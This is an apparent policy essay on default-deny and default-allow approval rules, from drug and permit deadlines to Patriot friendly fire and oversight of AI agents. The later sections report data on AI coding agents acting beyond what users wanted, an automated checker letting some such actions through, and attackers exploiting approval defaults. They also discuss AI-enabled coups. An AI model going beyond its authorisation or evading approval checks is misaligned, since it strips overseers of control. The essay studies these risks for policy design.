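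A 2016 law requires the EPA to make a finding on the risk of each new chemical before production starts. The time limits stayed the same. If the EPA misses them, it generally must refund the company's fee, but it must still finish the review before the company can start production.

The EPA now misses the deadline in most of its open cases. In January 2026 it had 446 new chemicals under review, according to the American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry group. Of these, 409 had waited more than 90 days and 307 at least a year. The *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports a backlog of 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January. Its count covers all submissions under the law's new-chemicals section, so it isn't directly comparable with the council's.

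There is no comparable backlog from before 2016, because requests left the queue when their time ran out, whether or not anyone had read them. An overworked regulator looks worse under default-deny than under default-allow, because unread requests stay in the queue, where companies can count them. If the fraud board had a default-allow rule, the legislature would need to ask how many requests took effect unread, because a backlog report wouldn't show them.

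Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* notes that companies often agree to give the EPA more than 180 days. They may prefer to wait longer than have the EPA impose a restriction in a hurry. By mid-2026, the EPA had made only 13 findings that year that a chemical or new use was unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, so companies had good reason to expect conditions.

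Congress left a shorter route for some chemicals, such as those a company makes in small amounts. Requests for these exemptions make up more than half of yearly applications, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Their review periods are 30 to 60 days. Before December 2024, a company seeking a low-volume exemption could start production if the EPA had not responded within 30 days. The EPA then amended its regulations to require its approval first, and a challenge to the amended rules was before a federal appeals court in 2026.

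The FDA and the EPA both work under default-deny, but the FDA answers most applications on time and the EPA does not. Fees and staff explain part of the difference, and the FDA also stands to lose money if it is late. So default-deny doesn't have to cause years of delay, though it probably will if the legislature gives the overseer too few staff.

### Why the FDA also uses default-allow

The FDA treats drug trials in people differently from drug sales. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA its animal results and a plan for the trial. The company may begin the trial 30 days later unless the FDA puts it on hold.

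This default-allow rule is safer than the 1938 rule on sales. An early trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers, who must normally give informed consent, while a drug on sale can reach millions of people. The FDA can also stop a trial at any time, including after the 30 days. In 1960, by contrast, withdrawing an approved drug was "quite a tedious procedure", as Kelsey put it.

The most important safeguard may be that an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve the trial before it starts. The board's approval must be explicit, even though the regulator can allow the trial by not objecting.

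The 30-day rule also closed the gap that Merrell had used. Before 1962, a company could hand out an experimental drug without first sending the FDA a plan. The amendments let the government require animal tests before human tests, and require the drug's manufacturer or the trial's sponsor to keep records and report the data.

A legislature could treat a small test of the fraud system like a drug trial and let it begin if the board does not respond within 30 days. This would be safe if the agency ran the system on old records and opened no investigations. But a "pilot" that covered every taxpayer in three states would be large-scale use labeled as a test, like Merrell's distribution of 2.5 million thalidomide tablets.

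Many people in the drug industry still consider American trials too slow. The health department introduced Operation Trialblazer, a plan to speed up research. Bilodeau (2026) reported on the plan in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, as trials continued to move to China. A 30-day limit on one regulator's answer doesn't remove the other causes of delay.

### Starting, pausing and restarting the clock

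Most review clocks, like Minnesota's, start only when an application is complete, and the regulator usually decides whether it is. A regulator under pressure can ask for one more document whenever the deadline approaches. The applicant can respond with an oversized file, as the fraud agency did when it submitted 900 pages before Christmas.

Suppose the fraud board asks the agency a question on day 12 of its 14 days, and the agency replies a week later. If the clock paused until the reply, the board has two days left to study it. If the clock restarts when the reply arrives, the board has 14 days. If the clock kept running, the agency's request took effect on day 14, before the reply arrived.

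If asking for missing information restarts the clock instead of pausing it, the board has a reason to ask late rather than early. A law could allow restarts but require the board to list everything missing within the first few days. If the agency sent an incomplete reply, the board could object again, but only about items on its first list or problems the reply had revealed.

Under some laws, an overseer must give reasons for a denial to prevent automatic approval. Junker and Jewart, two Pennsylvania lawyers, describe a township that voted against a warehouse plan before the deadline. Its letter said only that it was following recommendations from its planning commission and engineer. State law required it to name the defects in the application and the provisions the plan had failed to meet, so in 2024 a court held that the plan was deemed approved. That same week, the court upheld the deemed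 approval of a wedding venue on a farm because a zoning board had not begun its hearing within 60 days.

The Pennsylvania rule stops authorities from issuing vague refusals, but it penalises the neighbours, who had no part in writing the letter. The fraud board's law could require reasons without this penalty, for example by letting a court order the board to write a proper refusal within a week.

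### California and the neighbours

California's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977 treats a development as approved if a city or county misses its deadline. In a 1986 case, the city of Ojai had missed the deadline but argued that automatic approval would be unfair to neighbours who had received no notice. The court refused to let the city benefit from its own failure to notify them. The state legislature responded in 1987 by making public notice a condition of automatic approval. If the city or county didn't give notice, the applicant could do so, and the project would then be approved automatically if the city or county failed to act within 60 days.

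The public notice condition turned out to be strict. Ellinwood's *Mahon v. County of San Mateo* describes an applicant who asked in early 1999 for permits to build two houses. The county approved them, withdrew the approvals because it had forgotten to notify the neighbours, and then sent out notices. The neighbours objected, and the case went back and forth between county bodies for years. In 2004, the applicant sued, arguing that the county had missed its deadline long before. He lost in 2006 because the notices had described the houses but hadn't warned that they would be approved automatically if the county didn't act in time.

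This result was hard on Mahon, whose neighbours plainly knew about the houses and had already fought them. But a warning that silence means approval gives neighbours a reason to press the county for a decision, when they might otherwise wait for the hearing in the expectation of a vote.

California authorities also had an easier way to avoid the deadline, because the clock started only after they had decided how to handle a project's environmental review. Ellinwood explains that most of them finished that review when they were ready to approve the project, often at the same meeting, so the deadline put no pressure on them. State law set time limits for the environmental review too, but courts treated these as goals because the law stated no consequence for missing them. The legislature has amended the act since Ellinwood wrote, but an overseer could use the same method under any law that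 starts the clock only after an earlier step that has no enforceable deadline.

### Shot clocks for wireless sites

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets deadlines for other authorities rather than for itself. Phone companies need permission from cities and counties to put up antennas, and a 1996 federal law requires an answer within a "reasonable period of time". The FCC defined that period in days in 2009 and added rules for minor changes in 2014 and for small antennas in 2018.

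| Request | Days to answer | What happens if the authority is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change to an existing site | 60 | Deemed approval, once the company sends written notice |
| Small antenna on an existing structure | 60 | The company can sue |
| Small antenna on a new structure | 90 | The company can sue |
| Larger antenna on an existing structure | 90 | The company can sue |
| New tower or other large structure | 150 | The company can sue |

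Only requests in the first row are deemed approved if the authority doesn't answer in time. In 2012, Congress ordered local authorities to approve changes that don't substantially alter a site's dimensions. Since an authority has no right to refuse such a request, the public doesn't lose a legitimate refusal when it fails to answer. Its silence can let a company pass off a large change as a minor one, but the authority can still challenge that in court.

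For the other requests, where local officials have real discretion, the FCC presumes that a late answer is unlawful and leaves the company to ask a court for an order. This is closer to deemed refusal, because the company can't build until it gets permission from the authority or a court order.

The FCC also limits when authorities can stop the clock because an application is incomplete. For a small antenna, a city has 10 days to say what is missing and name the rule that requires it, and the clock restarts at zero when the company supplies the missing items. For larger projects, the city has 30 days, and the clock only pauses until the company replies. If the city sends its notice on day 30 and the company takes 20 days to reply, the 150-day deadline for a new tower moves to day 170. In 2020, the FCC ruled that the clock for minor changes starts when a company takes the first step in the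 local procedure and files papers showing that the change qualifies. A city therefore can't delay the start by requiring a series of meetings before it accepts the application.

In September 2025, the FCC began considering changes to its wireless rules and asked whether it should extend deemed approval to more requests. Its deadlines may be weaker after the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, which held that trial judges in civil enforcement cases don't have to accept the FCC's reading of a statute. A judge hearing a company's suit over a late permit might now decide independently what a "reasonable period" is. The decision would not weaken deadlines written into a statute.

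### Withdrawing and resubmitting the same request

Under the Clean Water Act, a dam that needs a federal licence also needs a certificate from the state saying that the dam will meet water quality standards. If the state doesn't act within a reasonable time, which can't exceed one year, it loses its right to require the certificate.

The power company PacifiCorp owned dams on the Klamath River in California and Oregon, and its licence expired in 2006. The company, the two states and others later agreed on a plan that might lead to the removal of the dams. To keep the one-year deadline for a decision from passing, PacifiCorp withdrew its request for certification each year and resubmitted it with a one-page letter and no new application. Meanwhile, it continued to run the dams on temporary annual licences.

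The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not joined the agreement. It argued that the states had lost their right to require certification, and a federal appeals court agreed in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019). The court held that the states and the company couldn't coordinate to avoid the one-year limit. It did not decide whether an applicant could restart the clock by withdrawing a request and submitting a truly new one.

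Two other appeals courts have since read the ruling narrowly. In 2021 and 2022, they overturned findings that North Carolina and California had lost their rights, because the evidence didn't show that the states had coordinated the withdrawals. States often can't finish a review in a year because the applicant's studies aren't ready, and a strict rule would push them to refuse requests they might have approved a few months later.

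Merrell's resubmissions gave Kelsey new data to review, but PacifiCorp's contained nothing new. A law could therefore restart the clock only for a request that had changed in some important way. It would also need to specify what the requester may do while a request is pending. If the fraud agency had to renew its approval each year but could keep the system running while the board considered the renewal, both might be content to leave the request undecided, and taxpayers would be the only ones who wanted a decision.

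### Decisions just before a deadline

A deadline can produce a quick answer that is worse than a slow one. The best-known evidence comes from the FDA's deadlines under the 1992 law. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first examined whether the deadlines changed when the agency approved drugs. They studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated, for each month of review, how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still under review.

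For the most urgent drugs, which had a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen by a factor of nearly 12. This peak did not exist before the deadlines were introduced. For ordinary drugs, the approval rate peaked in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth month after Congress shortened it to 10. This is strong evidence that the deadlines caused the peaks.

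Carpenter and colleagues then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs submitted after the deadlines began. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. They also had 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons, and they led to more safety alerts. If 10% of drugs approved at other times later received a new black-box warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean that about 27% of drugs approved near a deadline did.

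The comparison accounted for the disease each drug treated, the year, whether the drug was urgent, how many similar drugs existed and how experienced the company was. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers ran short of time for the final steps, such as discussing a drug's risks and deciding what its label should say. But the FDA didn't choose approval dates at random. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and have more problems later, which would produce a similar pattern even if nobody had rushed.

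In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the safety finding, arguing that the study had left out obvious confounding factors and contained clear errors in its data. After correcting the data and adding other factors, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was among the FDA officials who had criticised an earlier study by Carpenter, so the critics had an institutional interest in the result. That interest doesn't make them wrong, and a finding that disappears after corrections to the data is a weak basis for policy. The evidence that deadlines change the timing of decisions is much stronger than the evidence that they make drugs less safe.

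The FDA could also meet its deadline by refusing a drug for the time being. The FDA reports in preliminary figures for fiscal year 2025 that it met 8 of its 10 review goals. But it had approved only 76% of the previous year's urgent applications and 68% of the ordinary ones in the first round of review. Carpenter and colleagues studied only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so their results don't show whether deadlines also led to hasty refusals.

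A deadline's effects also depend on its length. *The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which deadlines speed up decisions but have highly non-linear effects on regulators. A legislature therefore shouldn't assume that cutting the fraud board's time from 14 days to seven would do twice as much harm as cutting it to about 10. If a proper review takes eight days, a seven-day limit would make one impossible.

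### France's general rule and its exceptions

France tried to apply default-allow to its whole administration through a law of November 2013. Two months of silence from an authority had generally meant refusal, but under the new principle it would mean acceptance. The law took effect for national bodies a year later and for local authorities in November 2015.

The law's exclusions included requests for money, dealings between public bodies and their own staff, and cases where automatic acceptance would threaten national security or public order. The government could add exceptions by decree, and it issued dozens of decrees. When the rule took effect for national bodies, it covered about 1,200 of some 3,600 procedures, and the rest were exceptions. Applicants had to look up their procedure to learn what silence meant, and usually it still meant refusal or a different time limit applied.

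The reform covered 1,200 procedures, which is a lot, and there were good reasons to keep refusal as the default for many of the excluded ones, so the exceptions don't prove that it failed. But even though the French government had just made acceptance the general rule, it was unwilling to let silence approve requests that affected security or public order. Much of the government AI that worries Forethought and O'Keefe would fall into those categories.

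### When the applicant is the state

The fraud board could borrow most of the technical rules in these laws. Its statute could define a complete request, require one early list of missing items, and state whether a question pauses or restarts the clock. It could also follow California and allow approval by silence only after public notice. A secret surveillance system would need a substitute, such as notice to a lawyer appointed to represent the public.

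Deemed approval is usually meant to protect private applicants from a slow state, and that reason doesn't apply when the applicant is a government agency. Delay may still harm the public, since fraud continues while the request is pending, but the legislature can weigh that harm without treating the agency as a victim.

Merrell could phone Kelsey and complain to her superiors, but a president whose agency wants the fraud system may be able to fire the board or cut its budget. Protecting the board from this pressure may therefore matter more than preventing delay. The executive can also classify facts the board needs. A drug company that withholds its data will probably not get approval, but under default-allow an agency could gain from sending as little as the law permits.

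Fees like those that sped up drug reviews would be awkward for the same reason. If agencies paid the board for each AI request, the board could hire more staff as its workload grew, but its income would depend on the agencies it oversees. Congress could reduce this problem by setting the fees in law and requiring agencies to pay them whatever the board decides.

An AI system can also change during the review, unlike the thalidomide in Merrell's first application, which was the same substance 14 months later. The fraud agency's contractor might replace the underlying model twice before the board answers, and an approval would cover software that nobody had reviewed. The agency would have to either freeze the version it submitted or report each important change and accept a new review clock. Under default-allow, it would have a reason to call every change minor, as a phone company does when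 it makes a tower taller.

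## Approvals built into AI systems

If the fraud board hasn't answered by day 15, a default-deny law forbids the agency from running its system, but a technician can still switch it on. The War Powers Resolution also has a clear default, and presidents have kept fighting after it took effect because nobody could make them stop. Software can apply a default itself if it is built not to run a step until it finds a recorded approval. This is most useful for action approvals, since no court or board could review thousands of individual steps a day afterwards.

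### What a software lock depends on

A law might require three board members to approve each time the fraud system opens a person's purchase records. If only the law prevents unapproved access, an investigator can still open the records without asking, and an auditor might find out months later. With a software lock, the database returns nothing unless the request carries three digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each board member holds one key, so the records stay closed if the board doesn't respond, whatever the agency thinks of the law.

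The protection still depends on who controls the system's settings, which determine which steps need approval, whose signatures count, how long the system waits, and what it does if no answer comes. If the agency's own administrators can change these settings, they can authorize their own signatures, remove purchase records from the protected list, or change the default from stopping to proceeding. Obeying the law would then be the agency's choice again. The board would be safer if the tax office held the records and ran the check, because the agency would need another body's help to change the settings.

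Commercial products usually leave this control with the customer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets a company's administrators choose the permission mode in which everyone's sessions start, or turn off the more automatic mode. Users can switch modes during a session, so a starting mode alone won't stop an employee from loosening the rules. Neither setting restrains the administrators. An agency that bought such a product would presumably be its own administrator, unless the law gave that job to someone else.

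Software applies default-allow more strictly than officials do. An official who may act after a silence can still decide not to, as the European Commission did with its fines on governments. A program with a 60-second timer acts whenever 60 seconds pass without an answer, even if a network fault kept the request from reaching anyone. A careful designer would start the timer only once the overseer's device had confirmed that the request was on the screen.

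### Consent and exception

Engineers have studied this choice since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) described ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts entirely alone. In the wording researchers now usually quote, a computer at the fifth level proposes an action and carries it out only if the human approves. At the sixth level, it carries out the action unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

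Researchers call the fifth level management by consent, which is a default-deny rule, and the sixth management by exception, which is a default-allow rule. Both give the reviewer seconds or minutes to respond.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the scale's single line from human control to computer control wrongly implies that people must lose control whenever machines do more. He also quotes Sheridan, who was himself surprised that readers took the levels so seriously. The fifth and sixth levels do differ, but the levels don't measure how much the human knows. Someone who must approve each step from a confusing screen may have less control than someone with a clear screen, a working veto and enough time to use it.

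### Experiments with drone operators and pilots

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two rules in 2002. Twelve people each controlled one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets, with a computer suggesting decisions. The participants worked under manual control, consent and exception. For half of them, 5% of the suggestions were wrong.

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) review this experiment and a 2004 follow-up. They report that consent gave the best performance scores, the best awareness of the situation and the most trust with up to four drones. Its effect on participants' reported workload varied with the number of drones and the reliability of the computer. The sample of twelve people was also small.

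The result may not hold for busier operators. Consent requires an answer for every action, and Cummings and colleagues cite their own experiments in which operators' performance fell sharply under consent as workload rose. In one, exception improved performance when the task was to schedule and carry out high-level jobs for several drones. They still think exception is dangerous in military command, where situations often arise that the computer's designers didn't foresee, but they are more comfortable with it for shutting down a nuclear reactor that is close to an accident.

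Operators can also give consent without thinking. In another study in the review, Dunlap and colleagues had people supervise four, six or eight armed drones. The computer proposed a plan, and the operator could accept it, reject it or submit another. Because the proposals were usually right, operators got used to accepting them, and under the more automated settings they attacked more things that weren't targets. The designers settled on a limit of four drones.

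Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents each while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out incorrectly. The automation needed the pilots' consent, but they often failed to notice the conflict and let the action through, especially when short of time. They were most likely to miss a problem when the automation did more than they expected.

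Olson and Sarter's experiment shows how management by consent, which requires a pilot's approval, can lead to the same result as management by exception, which lets the system act unless the pilot objects. A pilot who doesn't notice a problem may approve the action under the first rule or stay silent under the second, and either way it goes ahead. The experiment didn't test management by exception, so it can't show which rule is safer.

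The display is part of the difficulty. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page containing the evidence of an error still missed the error. The page was full of similar-looking numbers. In a 1999 study, pilots whose system loaded instructions into the autopilot automatically were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one.

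Management by exception makes it hard to decide when to intervene. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods had controllers, pilots and dispatchers work through a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own paths and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. A controller who steps in early has little evidence of a problem, but waiting for more may leave no time to fix it. An overseer with 60 seconds to veto an AI agent's action would face the same choice.

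When Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies*, the pilots strongly preferred consent, most often because it kept them in control. They moved towards exception when they imagined high time pressure, a heavy workload or an unimportant task. Letting unimportant actions go ahead without approval makes sense, but using exception under time pressure is riskier because a rushed pilot is less likely to notice an action that needs a veto. In the same survey, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point.

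The operators in these experiments were all at their controls, so the results are much better evidence of how well people answer requests than of what happens when nobody answers.

### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has two modes with opposite defaults. In semi-automatic mode it won't fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017), drawing on more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working on such systems.

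During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. These two friendly aircraft made up 18% of the 11 targets the units fired on in the campaign, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*.

Sources differ on how much time the operators had. Cummings and colleagues write that the system was running under management by exception and gave operators about 15 seconds to veto its decision. The British inquiry into the Tornado, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the operators had about a minute to decide and that they launched the missile. The two figures may cover different stages of an engagement. But if the operators chose to fire, the Tornado was lost because they mistakenly approved the launch,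 not because they failed to veto it.

The Patriot crew could make little use of the minute they had. As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, the Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal had failed, probably because of a power fault that its crew couldn't see. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the airspace. They had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

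The inquiry also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. A rule that made the crew wait could have saved the aircraft even if they had learned nothing new.

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, commanders wanted another check before a Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes, but put the launchers on standby so that it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

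Radar interference then made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the director had unknowingly approved a shot, and the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F/A-18.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The accident also suggests that an approval lock should accept as approval only an action that has no other purpose. If changing a setting can also count as approval, someone will eventually approve a step by accident.

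A different default might have suited the conditions better. The Patriot's largely automatic procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which a slow answer could be fatal. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in 30 days. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles did any damage, but it still recommended giving operators more control.

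Some campaigners reject both rules for weapons. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from ICRAC, a group that works for limits on robotic weapons, calls the consent rule unacceptable because operators come to trust the computer's choice and stop looking for contrary evidence. It rejects the exception rule because a short time to veto makes this worse and leaves operators no time to doubt the choice. Both objections apply to the Patriot cases, though a Patriot crew facing a real missile can't deliberate for long under any rule.

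### How people answer AI agents

AI agents now request approval far more often than a Patriot missile system does. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an alternative to permission prompts, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97%.

Since most commands are harmless, the better evidence of carelessness is Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, which most of the testers approved.

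Users also change the default when the prompts annoy them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. For 5% of users, the rule covered every command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

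These users started with default-deny but now have less protection than default-allow would give them, because they no longer see what the agent is about to do. If fraud investigators could adjust their own settings, many would probably do the same within weeks, and the system would still be described in law as requiring approval for every step.

Anthropic has another AI model answer most of the approval requests. That model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to the testers. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

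In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, the Patriot crews' equipment treated an order to get ready as permission to fire.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. Even so, it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

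### What agents do when nobody answers

In manual mode, Claude Code waits for the user to answer its approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but concedes that a user can't start a large task and walk away. An unanswered prompt stays pending and the action doesn't happen, as with an unanswered request under the Pentagon's weapons directive.

When the optional automated check in Anthropic's Claude Code blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. If it is running in the background and cannot ask anyone, it ends the whole process. A blocked action never goes ahead just because nobody answers. But many actions never go through the check. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder go ahead at once, partly because the user can inspect and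 undo the edits later.

Ending the process when nobody answers is a reasonable default for a coding agent, because a half-finished program seldom hurts anyone. It could be a bad default for an agent halfway through moving patients' prescriptions to a new database. A government system with this default also needs to be able to stop at a safe point.

Official guidance has concentrated on when an agent should ask for approval. Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, tells organisations to define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework also covers automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. A new version in May added guidance on access controls,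 monitoring and human approval for agents that operate in physical spaces such as warehouses, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*.

An agent that needs approval at a checkpoint should presumably stop there if nobody answers, which makes the checkpoint default-deny. An organisation following the guidance would still have to decide how long the agent waits, whom it asks next and what it does with the unfinished task.

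### Sixty seconds to disconnect a hospital

Stopping isn't always the cautious choice. Suppose a government AI agent that defends hospital computers detects what looks like ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. It proposes to disconnect one hospital's network, which would cut staff off from patient records and test results and force them to send some ambulances elsewhere. The agent gives a duty officer 60 seconds to answer, but the officer doesn't respond.

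| Default after 60 seconds | If the attack is real | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Default-allow: the agent disconnects the network | The attack stops spreading, but staff work without the network for hours | Staff work without the network for hours for no reason |
| Default-deny: the network stays connected | The attack keeps spreading until someone answers | The hospital carries on as normal |

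If the officer answers five minutes late under default-deny, they can still disconnect the hospital, but the attack has had five minutes to spread. Under default-allow, the officer can order the network back on, but technicians may need hours to check and restart everything. If the attack spreads in seconds, a late answer does little good under default-deny. If it spreads over hours, five minutes hardly matter, and default-deny avoids an unnecessary shutdown.

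The better default also depends on how often the alarms are real. Suppose each disconnection does one unit of harm, an attack that spreads does eight, and disconnecting in time prevents all of the attack's harm. If nobody answers 100 alarms, of which 10 are real, default-allow causes 100 disconnections, or 100 units of harm, while default-deny lets 10 attacks spread, which do 80 units. If 20 of the alarms are real, default-allow still causes 100 units of harm, but default-deny leads to 160.

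Default-allow does less harm on average when p × A is greater than D, where p is the chance that an alarm is real, A is the harm from an attack that spreads, and D is the harm from a disconnection. In this example, the two defaults do equal harm when one alarm in eight (12.5%) is real.

Even an accurate detector may not reach that level, because attacks are rare. Suppose the agent watches 1,000 hospitals, one comes under attack on a given day, and the agent raises a false alarm at 1% of the others. It will send about 10 false alarms along with the real one, so about 9% of its alarms will be real. The Patriot crews had the same problem, with thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile.

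An officer who answers can matter more than the default. The table shows the total harm in the earlier example of 100 alarms with 10 real attacks if the officer answers a random half of the alarms in time. It covers an officer who always gets the answer right and one who approves every request in that half without checking.

| Officer | Harm under default-allow | Harm under default-deny |
|---|---|---|
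| Never answers | 100 | 80 |
| Answers half, always correctly | 55 | 45 |
| Answers half, always yes | 100 | 90 |

A good officer cuts the harm by almost half under either default, a bigger gain than switching defaults. But under default-deny, an officer who approves everything is worse than no officer, because they approve needless disconnections. Given how Anthropic's testers behaved after 50 prompts, the hospital agency shouldn't assume its officers will be good, particularly on a night with many false alarms.

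Most officers would also struggle to make the right decision in a minute. They would need to know whether the hospital was running a planned software update that looked like an attack, and whether surgeons were performing an operation that relied on the network. Nobody can find that out by telephone in 60 seconds, so the agency would have to show it on the officer's screen with the request. Otherwise the officer would be as poorly informed as the Patriot crew without its communications equipment.

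Attackers can exploit either default. Under default-allow, someone can trick the government's own agent into taking a hospital offline by faking the signs of an attack at four in the morning, when the officer is unlikely to answer. Under default-deny, someone launching a real attack can keep the agent from acting by cutting the officer's connection or flooding the officer with other alarms.

The agency can also change the 60-second wait. If tests showed that this kind of ransomware took 20 minutes to spread from one ward to the rest of the hospital, the agency could give the officer 10 minutes, enough time to phone the hospital. If it spread in 30 seconds, a 60-second wait would give the hospital little protection under either default.

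## The case for default-deny and the case for default-allow

The better default for the hospital agent depended on how often its alarms were real and how fast an attack could spread. People who argue about government AI in general rarely have numbers like these, and rely on broader claims about whom to trust and which mistakes the government can correct.

O'Keefe openly defends default-deny. In its 2026 documents, the Pentagon calls for speed and criticizes internal hurdles, but it does not propose treating silence as approval. Still, the reasons that officials and their supporters give for speed also support default-allow, and a legislature choosing a default would have to address them.

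### The argument for default-deny

This argument concludes that the government should not use AI for certain purposes until an overseer has said yes. It has four premises.

1. Some government uses of AI do harm that later remedies cannot undo.

O'Keefe worries that a malicious government could point a crime-finding system at its opponents and ignore its allies. Each prosecution might be lawful on its own, and it is very hard for defendants to prove that prosecutors singled them out. Even if a defendant won two years later, the court could not rerun an election held in the meantime.

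*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda from the Institute for Law & AI (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), warns that AI systems may work so fast that they finish an unlawful action before a judge can stop it. The victims would then have to seek a remedy, which is especially hard to get from the federal government.

The premise is true of only some uses of government AI. An agency can usually repay a benefit that its software wrongly withheld. O'Keefe accepts this limit, so his ban covers only a list of protected uses. The premise therefore supports default-deny only for those uses.

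2. AI removes the soldiers and civil servants who could refuse or delay unlawful orders, so approval must replace that check.

The people who carry out a president's orders have their own values and their own duty to obey the law. O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that the law protects employees who refuse to break it, and that those who follow illegal orders may face prosecution under a later president. An AI system built for obedience would have none of these reasons to refuse. It could also do the work of a whole department, and so could do more damage than one bad official.

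Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies the same reasoning to armies. Coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, but their leaders still had to persuade those soldiers to take part. Leaders whose robots obeyed only them would not need to persuade anyone. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be blindly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But a head of state is often the lawful commander and can press for obedience, and a crisis may cut testing short. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when a court and a president disagree about what is legal.

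As examples of people restraining governments, the research agenda cites the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, Abu Ghraib and the Snowden leaks. In these cases people exposed abuses after they had happened, so they are better evidence for leaks than for refusals. Refusals may leave little trace, since a leader who expects one may never give the order. Officials also resist lawful orders. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) recalled from his time as a junior Justice Department lawyer that the bureaucracy is very hard to govern. Someone who voted for the president might see losing some of this resistance as a gain.

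AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders themselves. O'Keefe has argued for building government AI to follow the law, but he thinks the law will always have gaps that a clever system could exploit. Current policy limits who else can refuse. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The White House text of President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on. Although the military has good reason not to let a supplier switch off its software in a war, suppliers can also be a check. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, recount that Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The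 Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

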